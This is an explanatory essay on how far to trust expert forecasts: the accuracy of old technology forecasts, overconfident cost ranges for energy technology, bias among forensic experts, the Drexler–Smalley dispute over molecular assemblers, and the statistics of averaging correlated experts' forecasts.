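Accuracy differed by type of technology. Forecasts about sensing, communications, electronic warfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.004), though the evidence for it was weaker (P = 0.035) when Kott and Perconti stopped counting half-true forecasts as valid. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. One possible reason, suggested by Albright in his own study, is that computers had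 already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so a forecaster could do well by assuming this would continue.

A larger limitation, which Kott and Perconti acknowledged, is that they checked only what the forecasters had predicted. A forecaster who is right about all 20 items on a list may still have missed the technology that decides the next war. Kott and Perconti considered such omissions as serious as predicting something that never appears, but did not try to measure them.

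### Cost ranges that are too narrow

Governments planning energy policy need estimates of what solar panels or nuclear reactors will cost in ten or twenty years. They often get these through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts. Each expert usually gives three costs: a low one (the 10th percentile), with a 10% chance that the true cost will be lower; a median, with an even chance that it will be higher or lower; and a high one (the 90th percentile), with a 10% chance that it will be higher.

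An expert who answers $40, $60 and $100 per megawatt-hour is therefore giving an 80% chance that the cost will fall between $40 and $100. About eight in ten such ranges should contain the eventual cost. In general-knowledge experiments, people's ranges are far too narrow. The ranges they give with 90% confidence usually contain the true value only 30–60% of the time.

*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) summarizes retrospective reviews of expert forecasts of technology cost and performance. According to that summary, many of the forecasts were inaccurate and often seriously overconfident, with the real values falling outside the forecast ranges too often.

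Researchers have surveyed experts twice about the future cost of wind power. In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 leading specialists for *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*. Over the next five years, costs fell much further than the specialists had predicted. Researchers repeated the survey in 2020 for *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, and the new forecasts of costs in 2050 were about half those made in 2015, so experts will probably need to revise them again.

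The 2020 experts allowed for wind costs falling further than their central forecast. In their low-cost case, which they gave a 10% chance of being beaten, costs fall by 54–64% by 2050, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*. It is too early to know whether they allowed for a large enough fall.

One obvious remedy is to warn experts about overconfidence before they answer. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, gathered 19 elicitations, with 215 experts in all, on the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. To compare technologies with very different costs, they measured each expert's uncertainty relative to the median:

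uncertainty range = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) ÷ 50th percentile

For the expert who answered $40, $60 and $100, this is 60 ÷ 60, or 1. With other differences held constant, experts gave ranges about 33% wider in face-to-face interviews than online or by post. This was surprising because the online surveys were designed to teach experts about overconfidence and showed them graphs of their own answers. The result suggests that a warning on a screen does less to widen experts' ranges than an interviewer who keeps asking what else could happen. It doesn't prove that warnings are useless, since nobody compared the same online survey with and without them.

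The interviews mostly lowered the bottom of the range of cost forecasts and left the top about where it was. Experts who talked to an interviewer described breakthroughs with lower costs. Energy costs in recent years have usually been below the experts' medians, so extending the low end was probably right, but that is still a guess because the forecasts are for 2030. Nemet and colleagues also noted that experts who agree to a long interview may have been more open-minded to begin with.

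An expert's background made a smaller difference. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than people in industry, and Europeans gave ranges about 12% narrower than Americans. The technology mattered too, with ranges narrowest for solar power and 63% wider for carbon capture, which few companies had built. Experts can be most confident about the technology they know best and still underestimate how fast it is changing. *Clean technology cost projections*, a survey of the field, notes that many cost projections for solar and batteries have remained too pessimistic.

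### Experts against trend lines

If an expert's median is too high and the range too narrow, a formula might do better. The two most common ones for technology costs are known as Moore's law and Wright's law. In this use, Moore's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law says that it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

C(x) = C₀ × (x ÷ x₀)^(−b)

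Here C₀ is today's cost, x₀ is the total produced so far, x is the total produced by some later date, and b measures how quickly cost falls as total production grows. If b is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20%. After three doublings, the cost is 0.8³, or 51%, of what it was.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both approaches on the same outcomes. They found six energy technologies with both expert elicitations and known 2019 costs. They then made forecasts with versions of the two laws, using only the data available at various earlier dates, and compared these forecasts with what happened.

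The formulas' 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. This may be partly because the width of a model's range can be based on how far past costs strayed from the trend, while an expert has to imagine how things might go unusually badly or well.

The formulas also forecast poorly. In five of the six cases, forecasts were higher than the real cost, which Meng and colleagues attributed to widespread policies, market forces and social change. The two laws project costs forward at the old rate of change, so they miss an acceleration just as people do. The researchers also warned against generalizing from six related technologies over at most ten years, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. If governments subsidize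 clean energy, several of these costs fall together, so the six cases may be closer to one or two independent ones.

Experts may also hold back forecasts they privately think plausible. Ajay Gambhir, a researcher on energy costs, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that much. If he is right, some of the error comes from experts' reluctance to say what they think in public, and anonymous surveys might reduce it. He also thought prices might hit a floor, and solar prices did rise slightly in early 2021, when polysilicon became expensive.

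Forecasting with a formula also takes judgement. To use Wright's law for a given year, forecasters have to estimate how much the industry will have produced by then. At a 20% learning rate, three doublings of cumulative production bring the cost down to 51% of its starting level, and five bring it down to 33%. Forecasters must also decide what counts as one technology. *The structure of technological learning* found that, at the same learning rate, the projected cost of machines that make hydrogen from water differed substantially depending on whether learning was shared across designs and regions.

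A bigger difficulty for speculative technology is that a machine nobody has built has no cost history to extend, so experts are often the only source of information. One promising approach is to ask them about things they can judge better than cost. As *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* explains, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex each component's design was and how much it would need to be customized for each customer. They then turned the ratings into a learning rate, using data on how quickly similar products had become cheaper.

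In tests of this method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. These technologies were already known to have succeeded, so the method still needs a test on something new, but it makes sensible use of what an engineer knows about a machine.

### What past forecasts can and can't teach

Muehlhauser hoped to use such records to learn how much to trust forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. In a later review for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, he concluded that he had learned little from the records.

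Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 one group predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a forecast had to be right to count as reliable. Even precise forecasts can be hard to score. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. The forecast was less than 3% too high, but it overstated the rise since 1972 by nearly a quarter, so its score depends on which error is measured. Sometimes the facts are also hard to find. When researchers checked a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, their two sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people 15 or older.

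Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration without research like Muehlhauser's on Kahn and Wiener. Hardly any study has a baseline either, such as educated outsiders' guesses on the same questions. In 1981, for example, researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care, half of which were predicted to happen within 30 years and half of which were not. Thirteen of the predictions (72%) proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But nobody put the same questions to ordinary newspaper readers, who might also have got 13 right.

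Muehlhauser was unconvinced by Fye and colleagues' comparisons with random guesses for a similar reason. His foundation paid for a follow-up, Mullins (2018), which set out to check at least 400 long-term forecasts, but Muehlhauser judged that it supported no major conclusions either. One problem was that it treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which makes little sense for a forecast of, say, the fuel economy of cars in 2000.

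He also doubted the forecasters had tried very hard. Most had no reason to think anyone would check their forecasts, and few were competing with others on the same questions. Forecasters with money or reputation at stake might do better. He could not tell how closely the old forecasts resemble his foundation's, because the forecasters' training and the questions are different.

These objections make the overall success rates nearly useless as a guide to the next forecast, but they matter less for comparisons within one study, where the same judges applied the same rules to every item. Forecasts about computing and information did better than others in all three of the larger studies. They may have been easier to get right, since "pervasive business use of computers" was fairly predictable by 1967. Still, a reader has some reason to trust a forecast more when it extends a long and steady trend.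 The finding that accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead also holds up reasonably well, although the evidence comes mainly from Fye and colleagues.

The evidence on cost ranges is stronger because it avoids two of Muehlhauser's main complaints. An expert who gives a 10th and a 90th percentile has stated a probability, and anyone can compare the eventual cost with that range. Meng and colleagues also used trend formulas as a baseline. A reader given an expert's cost range for a new technology should therefore widen it, especially at the low end if the product is mass-produced. Nobody has yet measured how much wider the range should be for a technology that does not exist.

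## Why do equally qualified experts contradict each other?

Overconfidence can make two experts seem further apart than they are. If one engineer is 80% sure that power from a new reactor will cost $40–60 per megawatt-hour and another is 80% sure of $80–120, at most one of them can be right. Wider, more realistic ranges might have overlapped. But overconfidence doesn't explain why one engineer estimated a lower cost than the other, and neither does Gibson's law, the adage that every expert has an equal and opposite expert. What a reader can learn about the technology from a disagreement depends on its cause.

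### When the parties choose the experts

A party to a dispute can usually find an expert who agrees with it, even when few do. If 3% of a profession reject the majority view and a lawyer phones members at random, the chance of reaching at least one dissenter in *n* calls is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 78% after 50 calls and 95% after 100. The court then hears one expert on each side, just as it would if the profession were evenly split.

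Experts may also move towards a client's position after they take the job. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) explains that records of real trials can't separate this shift from selection, because the lawyers may have picked experts who already leaned their way. So Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues ran an experiment that assigned experts to clients at random.

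For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' case files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the participants falsely believed they were consulting on a large legal case about whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences. A retired lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes, telling half of them that he was with the prosecution and the other half the defence. Everyone then scored the same three main files.

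The experts used two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist is scored out of 40 and requires the evaluator to judge traits such as superficial charm. On this checklist, experts who believed they were working for the prosecution scored each of the three offenders about three points higher on average than those who believed they were working for the defence. The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, which requires less judgement.

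The largest effect was *d* = 0.85, meaning the two groups' average scores differed by 0.85 times the standard deviation within a group. If scores follow a bell curve and one expert is picked at random from each side, the prosecution expert would give the offender the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. Comparing those two percentages probably exaggerates the employer's influence, because experts on the same side also differed a lot. In one case the prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35 and the defence experts' from about 17 to 34, according to RSOL Wisconsin's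 *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a blog summary of the study. An average gap of three points with *d* = 0.85 implies a standard deviation of about 3.5. With that much spread, roughly 12% of pairs would show a gap that large in the prosecution's favour even if the employer made no difference. On this rough estimate, the employer more than doubled the rate of six-point gaps, which is still a large effect for a 15-minute talk.

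Murrie acknowledged in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every participant showed the bias. But the participants worked only from files, and an expert in a real case may spend weeks with the lawyers and interview the offender, so the bias may be stronger in practice.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told them which side had hired them. Their ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly by side, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more. Participants did a short online task for a voucher worth a few euros, so they had little reason to please a client.

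Experts choose their clients too. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty which side they would work for in capital cases. Most (68%) would work for either side or the court, and 20% would refuse all such cases. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but never for the prosecution, and this group opposed the death penalty most strongly. Nobody would work only for the prosecution, so the result doesn't look much like Gibson's law, though Neal measured what people said they would do, not the cases they took.

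Some disagreement would remain even if a court appointed every expert. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Why Do Forensic Experts Disagree?* summarizes research that also attributes disagreement to uneven training, unstandardized methods and personal thresholds. One evaluator may consistently score people higher than a colleague does, regardless of who is paying.

### How two visible experts can hide a lopsided profession

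Companies can use the same method outside the courtroom. Researchers call it manufactured doubt, which *The science of spin* defines as deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts and evidence to promote an agenda.

The tobacco industry is the best-documented case. By 1950, medical journals had published strong evidence linking smoking with lung cancer. In 1954, the heads of the largest US tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the executives to fund science rather than shun it, and they set out to amplify the scientists who doubted the link. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that internal documents later showed the companies knew smoking was dangerous. The committee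 continued under another name until a 1998 legal settlement required it to dissolve.

This strategy could work even if the scientists the industry funded were sincere. If a few researchers in a large field sincerely doubt a finding, a sponsor can pay for their laboratories and publicity, and the public will hear from them far more often than their numbers justify.

Journalists can unintentionally create the same impression by quoting one expert from each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers correct for this when they know how many experts hold each view. All participants saw a table showing how many experts on a panel took each view, with film critics judging a film in some experiments and economists judging a statement about the economy in others. Some participants also read one comment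 from each side, and Koehler told them how he had selected the comments.

Participants who saw the two comments perceived less agreement overall and were worse at telling the issues with a strong consensus from those without one, even though the comments added nothing to what the table showed about the balance of opinion. These participants were about one-third less likely to believe that there was a consensus, according to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*.

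Stating the consensus can still help. Northwestern University (2022) reported on an experiment by Megan Imundo and David Rapp in which participants gave less weight to people who deny climate change when the researchers emphasized what most experts think. The two findings are compatible, since a reminder of the consensus could reduce the distortion without removing it.

The public also underestimates how much climate scientists agree. About 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but public estimates of that agreement are around 57–67%, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. It's harder to say how much of this gap is due to news coverage. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 expert scientists.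 The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles overall, but in only 1% more in mainstream outlets alone. Even equal coverage gives the minority far more prominence than its share of the field. However, the researchers counted every mention of a name, as their *Addendum* notes, so an article attacking a contrarian counted the same as one praising him.

Readers can correct for false balance on climate change because researchers have counted how many experts hold each view. There is often no such count for technology that hasn't been built, and it may be unclear who qualifies as an expert.

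### When experts choose their field

Surveys of specialists can be biased because specialists choose their own fields. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that the best-informed opinions tend to be the most biased by this selection. Few people would spend a career on string theory, an unconfirmed theory in fundamental physics, if they thought it was a dead end. A survey of string theorists will therefore find more support for it than a survey of physicists in general.

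The essay cites a survey of philosophers in which 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, the view that God exists, compared with 16% of all respondents. If studying the philosophy of religion never changed anyone's mind, selection alone would have to produce this difference, and theists would have to be about 12 times as likely as other philosophers to go into the field. This is because the odds of theism are 70:30, or about 2.3, among the specialists and 16:84, or about 0.19, among all respondents, and the first figure is about 12 times the second.

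It is plausible that believers are more likely to specialize in the philosophy of religion, since they have a strong reason to care about the subject. But specialists could also be more likely to believe in God because the arguments are better than most philosophers realize, and the specialists found this out by studying them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people what they believed before they entered the field and again years later.

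This kind of selection can happen even if everyone is rational. Suppose all researchers reason perfectly and want the same things, but happen to have seen different evidence. Those who have seen evidence for a hypothesis will expect to learn more by studying it, so more of them will join the field. A reader of the essay objected that perfectly rational people who know each other to be rational can't keep disagreeing. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved this in 1976 for people who start from the same prior probabilities. The author replied that agreement would require researchers to share every belief faster than they form new ones.

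Another commenter made a better objection, that physicists reliably reach a consensus once good evidence is available, whatever they believed when they chose their speciality. This limits the paradox to questions that evidence has not yet settled, which include most questions about speculative technology. People who think that a proposed machine is nonsense rarely spend ten years studying it, so its supporters usually know the details best. The essay uses homeopathy as an example. Its author rejects homeopathy but expects that a homeopath would sound better informed than he would in a debate.

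The people who have thought most about the effects of advanced AI often took those effects seriously before they began. Asking people in a neighbouring field reduces this selection bias, but they know less about the subject and may have avoided it because they thought it was silly.

### When experience doesn't produce skill

Even an expert whom nobody selected may have no skill at answering the question. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau tried to explain why studies had found impressive judgement in some professions and very little in others. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters and test pilots did well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers did badly.

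Shanteau argued that how well experts perform depends mainly on the task. They tend to do well when they judge physical things that change little, when similar problems recur, when they can break a problem into parts, and when they find out whether they were right. They tend to do badly when they have to predict human behaviour, when each case is unique, and when feedback is poor. Training and intelligence don't make up for poor feedback, because people can't learn from mistakes they never find out about.

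Daniel Kahneman studied errors in judgement, while Gary Klein admired the intuition of experienced firefighters, but they reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, since people can feel sure of a judgement simply because it makes a coherent story.

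A forecast of when a new technology will arrive usually fails both tests. Feedback is slow because it takes roughly 40 yes-or-no forecasts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from someone tossing a coin, at the 5% significance level. A weather forecaster makes that many in six weeks, but a technologist who makes one ten-year forecast every year would wait nearly 50 years for the fortieth result, and the industry would have changed by then.

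Failed forecasts normally expose a bad rule of thumb, but two engineers assessing speculative technology can rely on opposite rules for their whole careers without either rule being discredited. This helps to explain why equally qualified experts contradict each other instead of all making the same mistake.

The conditions apply to particular judgements, though, not to whole professions. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. That is a reason to ask experts how complex a component is, as Sievert and colleagues did, instead of what the whole machine will cost. The conditions also concern only intuition, so they don't count against an argument from well-tested physics, such as the one against perpetual motion.

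### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

Experts can also seem to contradict each other because they are answering different questions. This happened in a dispute about nanotechnology between Eric Drexler, an engineer, and Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed machines the size of large molecules, which he called assemblers. They would hold reactive molecules in precise positions so that chemical bonds formed where a designer wanted them, and some could build copies of themselves. He gave a more technical account in *Nanosystems* (1992), with calculations of how stiff the parts would have to be to work despite thermal motion.

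Smalley explained in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) why it mattered whether assemblers could copy themselves. About 30 grams of material might contain 6 × 10²³ atoms. An assembler that placed a billion atoms per second would need 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or 19 million years, to put them together. But if it could copy itself, 60 doublings would give about 10¹⁸ machines, which together could do the job in under a thousandth of a second. Both the promise of assemblers and the fear that they might multiply out of control depended on self-copying.

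Smalley then argued that such machines were impossible, for two reasons. He called the first the problem of fat fingers. Atoms in a chemical reaction are influenced by their neighbours, so an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each one, and there isn't room for so many fingers in a space a few atoms wide. The second was the problem of sticky fingers. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, and the atom they carried would often bond to them and not come off.

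Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a tool would carry one reactive group to the right spot, and the structure around it would hold everything else in place. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in living cells that build proteins) already assemble molecules precisely without fingers. In an exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water and can't make steel or silicon chips. His claim about water was too strong, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in nearly dry solvents. Drexler answered that he was proposing dry machinery, not enzymes, and Smalley replied that Drexler had gone back to ignoring real chemistry.

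Drexler and Smalley were talking past each other in at least two ways. Smalley was attacking the idea of a machine that could build almost anything, which Drexler's early writing had encouraged people to imagine, while Drexler was defending a narrower set of reactions. They also disagreed about who had to prove what. Drexler thought it was enough to show that a design broke no physical law, but Smalley wanted to see a specific reaction that would work. Both can be right, because a machine may be possible under every known law even if nobody knows how to make it.

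Drexler and Smalley also compared assemblers to different things. Drexler thought of them as very small factory equipment, which does what its designers intend. Smalley compared them to reactions in a laboratory flask, where molecules often react in ways the chemist didn't want. Each man's expectations were reasonable given his comparison, and no machine existed that could show which comparison was the better guide.

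Experiments have since answered part of the question. *Mechanical Vertical Manipulation of Selected Single Atoms* (Oyabu et al., 2003) reported using the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put atoms back. So a tool can control at least some reactions without a finger for every atom, and it can release the atoms it picks up. *Sequence-Specific Peptide Synthesis by an Artificial Small-Molecule Machine* (Lewandowski et al., 2013) described a different approach that also worked on a small scale, an artificial molecule that moves along a track, picks up amino acids and joins them in order. But it worked in solution and used only three amino acids, so it is still far from a factory.

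Whether molecular manufacturing could work is still an open question. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how many kinds of reaction it could use, how fast it would run or how often it would make errors, and recommended experiments. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler or one that copies itself from simple chemicals. Eric Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing would not need free-standing machines that copy themselves, which removed one point of Drexler's dispute with Richard Smalley.

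Smalley's case has not given a clear result for Clarke's law, although it seems an ideal test because he was a distinguished scientist of 58 when he called assemblers impossible. His argument about fingers was wrong as a general rule, but his doubt about assemblers has held up for 25 years.

### When a contradiction is informative

When rival parties each pick an expert, readers can learn almost nothing about the evidence from the experts' disagreement, because the parties would have found opposing experts whether the profession was split 50–50 or 97–3. The same is true when a news story quotes a pair of opposing experts. Gibson's law states that for every PhD there is an equal and opposite PhD. This is roughly right in such cases, since somebody can nearly always find an opposing PhD, but the two are not equal when one of them speaks for only 3% of the profession.

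People tend to join a field because they already think it is promising, so some disagreement between a field and its neighbours is predictable. A reader should discount that disagreement without ignoring it. Disagreement inside the field deserves more attention. If many string theorists came to doubt string theory, self-selection could not explain their doubt, since they had all once thought the theory worth a career.

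When experts are answering different questions, the first step is to restate their claims so that both sides address the same one. Much of the dispute between Drexler and Smalley disappears if both use "possible" to mean "breaks no physical law", or both use it to mean "we know how to make it". The remaining questions, such as how often a dry assembler would make errors, are uncertain because neither man had data that could answer them.

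Among the causes of expert disagreement, lack of feedback most often points to real uncertainty. If experts who weren't chosen for their views interpret a question the same way and still disagree, the available evidence is probably too weak to settle it. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, considers this kind of disagreement normal and even healthy on unsettled questions (*Expert Disagreement*, 2017). He also describes a sign that a disagreement isn't purely about evidence. In the 2017 debate over US health insurance, experts who expected a proposed law to save a lot of money also tended to expect few people to lose coverage, while those who expected small savings expected heavy losses. The law could easily have produced both large savings and heavy coverage losses, so when experts' answers to separate factual questions line up like this, their preferences are probably influencing their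 estimates.

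## What does the spread of expert opinion tell us about the truth?

If three experts name three different years for a technology's arrival, at least two of them are wrong, and the further apart the years are, the larger their errors must be. Agreement among experts doesn't show that their errors are small, because they may all be wrong together. Some short algebra makes both points exact and explains why the average of several forecasts is often better than most people would expect from the individual forecasts.

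### The error of an average

Suppose that several experts each forecast the year of an event. Call an expert's forecast x, the mean of all the forecasts m, and the true year t. The expert's error is the distance from her forecast to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now take the average over all the experts. The middle term disappears, because the distances above and below the mean cancel out. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the forecasts, which measures how spread out they are. Rearranging what is left gives:

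squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

For example, three experts forecast 2030, 2040 and 2080, and the event happens in 2035. The mean forecast is 2050.

| Forecast | Error in years | Squared error | Distance from the mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | −5 | 25 | −20 | 400 |
| 2040 | +5 | 25 | −10 | 100 |
| 2080 | +45 | 2,025 | +30 | 900 |
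| Average | | 692 | | 467 |

The squared error of the mean is the experts' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, or 692 − 467 = 225, so the mean is wrong by 15 years. Two of the three experts were only five years out, but nobody could have known in advance which two, and picking one expert at random would have given an average squared error of 692. Because a variance is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the average for a randomly chosen expert.

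The same equation sets a minimum for the experts' errors before anyone knows the true date. The squared error of the mean can't be negative, so the average squared error must be at least as large as the variance. Here the variance is 467, so whatever year the event happens in, these three forecasts will have a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of at least about 22 years.

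Close agreement among experts does not limit how wrong they can be. If the three experts had said 2058, 2060 and 2062, their average squared error would have been 628, slightly lower than before. But the variance of their forecasts would have been only 3, so averaging them would have removed almost none of that error, and the mean would have been wrong by 25 years.

Experts can also agree for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1983) pointed out that economic forecasters use the same public data and read each other's predictions, and that a cautious forecaster may not want to stray far from the prevailing view.

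The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s to reduce this kind of pressure. Experts answer anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a review of the technique by Rowe and Wright, describes an experiment of theirs in which some participants saw the group's averages between rounds, others saw written reasons without averages, and others simply answered again. The participants who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups did, but only their changes tended to be improvements. Rowe and Wright therefore advised against running extra rounds to force a consensus when panelists have well-founded reasons to differ.

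### How many independent opinions are a thousand experts worth?

Averaging removes the errors that differ from one expert to the next, and leaves the errors that they share. Suppose that each expert's error has the same variance, σ², and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one expert's error reveals nothing about another's, and if r is 1, all the experts make the same error. The mean of n forecasts then has an expected squared error of:

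(σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With fully independent experts, r is 0 and the expected squared error is σ² divided by the number of experts. Setting the two results equal gives the number of independent experts who would do as well as the n correlated ones:

independent equivalent = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, introduced this way of counting. The results surprised many people:

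| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A thousand experts whose errors correlate at 0.3 provide about as much information as 3.3 independent experts. A million would provide hardly any more, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) wrote in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds "very little".

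Economists have enough old forecasts to measure r. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked American forecasters about growth and inflation every quarter since 1968. The forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.80–0.84 for growth and 0.58–0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead they forecast. By the formula, the 40 or so current forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters for next quarter's growth and 1.7 for next quarter's inflation.

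Averaging the predictions of five of these forecasters reduced the squared error for the next quarter by about 16% for growth and 34% for inflation, compared with relying on one. Averaging fifteen increased those reductions only to about 19% and 39%. Diebold and colleagues concluded that five to ten representative forecasters provide most of the benefit. They also proved that when some pairs of experts are more correlated than others, the formula still gives the average result for all groups of a given size, if r is calculated from the average covariance and average variance of the errors.

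Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* presents a mathematical model of why experts' opinions are so similar. Each expert in the model forms an estimate by weighing several pieces of evidence and makes some random error. Two experts' estimates are more alike when they weigh the evidence in the same way and make smaller random errors, but the most important factor is usually how strongly the pieces of evidence are correlated with each other. Two engineers could therefore rely on different indicators and still make the same mistake if both indicators depended on the same industry boom.

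Broomell and Budescu cited correlations between experts of 0.76–0.79 in medicine, 0.82–0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84–0.97 in sports forecasting. Not all of these figures can be used as r, the correlation between experts' errors. Two accurate experts will give similar estimates even if their small errors are unrelated, so a high correlation between estimates can be a sign of accuracy. A high correlation between errors always makes the average less reliable.

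Someone assembling a panel can reduce shared error. Broomell and Budescu cite Robin Hogarth's earlier result that adding experts who lower the average correlation within a panel helps more than adding those with the best individual records. Rowe and Wright similarly recommended 5 to 20 experts with different specialities. For a proposed reactor, a fourth nuclear physicist would probably add less than the first person who has managed a large construction project.

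When a technology has never been built, there are no past errors from which to calculate r, the correlation between experts' errors, and the forecasts alone aren't enough to estimate it. An error that all the experts share moves every forecast by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their spread. If each expert's error has variance σ², the variance of the forecasts (calculated with n − 1 in the denominator) is on average only σ²(1 − r).

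Suppose that 1,000 experts forecast a date and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 years. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the mean is 20 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.6 years. If the correlation between any two experts' errors (r) is instead 0.3, each expert's error variance is 400 ÷ 0.7, or about 571, because the spread of answers doesn't include the error they share. The mean of the 1,000 forecasts is then only as accurate as the mean of about 3.3 independent ones, and its typical error is about 13 years. Both cases could produce the same 1,000 answers, so a narrow margin of error for a large survey's average shows how precisely the survey measured expert opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

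### Doubt within experts and differences between them

So far each expert has given a single number, but an expert who says 2040 may be nearly certain or may be guessing. Suppose a reader picks an expert at random and adopts that expert's whole range of probabilities. The reader's total uncertainty has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

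The first part is doubt within each expert, and the second is disagreement between experts. Either can be large when the other is small.

For example, suppose three economists all forecast inflation of 3%, each with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 4, the variance between them is 0, and the total is 4. Three other economists forecast 1%, 3% and 5%, each with a standard deviation of half a point. The average variance within their forecasts is 0.25, the variance between them is 2.67, and the total is 2.92. Reporting only the six central forecasts would make the first group look certain and the second confused, although the first group is more uncertain overall.

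Zarnowitz and Lambros tested whether disagreement is a good substitute for uncertainty. They used an earlier period of the same American survey, from 1968 to 1981, because respondents had to give single forecasts and also divide 100 percentage points of probability among possible rates of inflation and of growth in the money value of national output. They kept the 80 people who had answered at least 12 of the surveys, and matched 3,378 of their probability distributions with the same person's single forecast for the same period.

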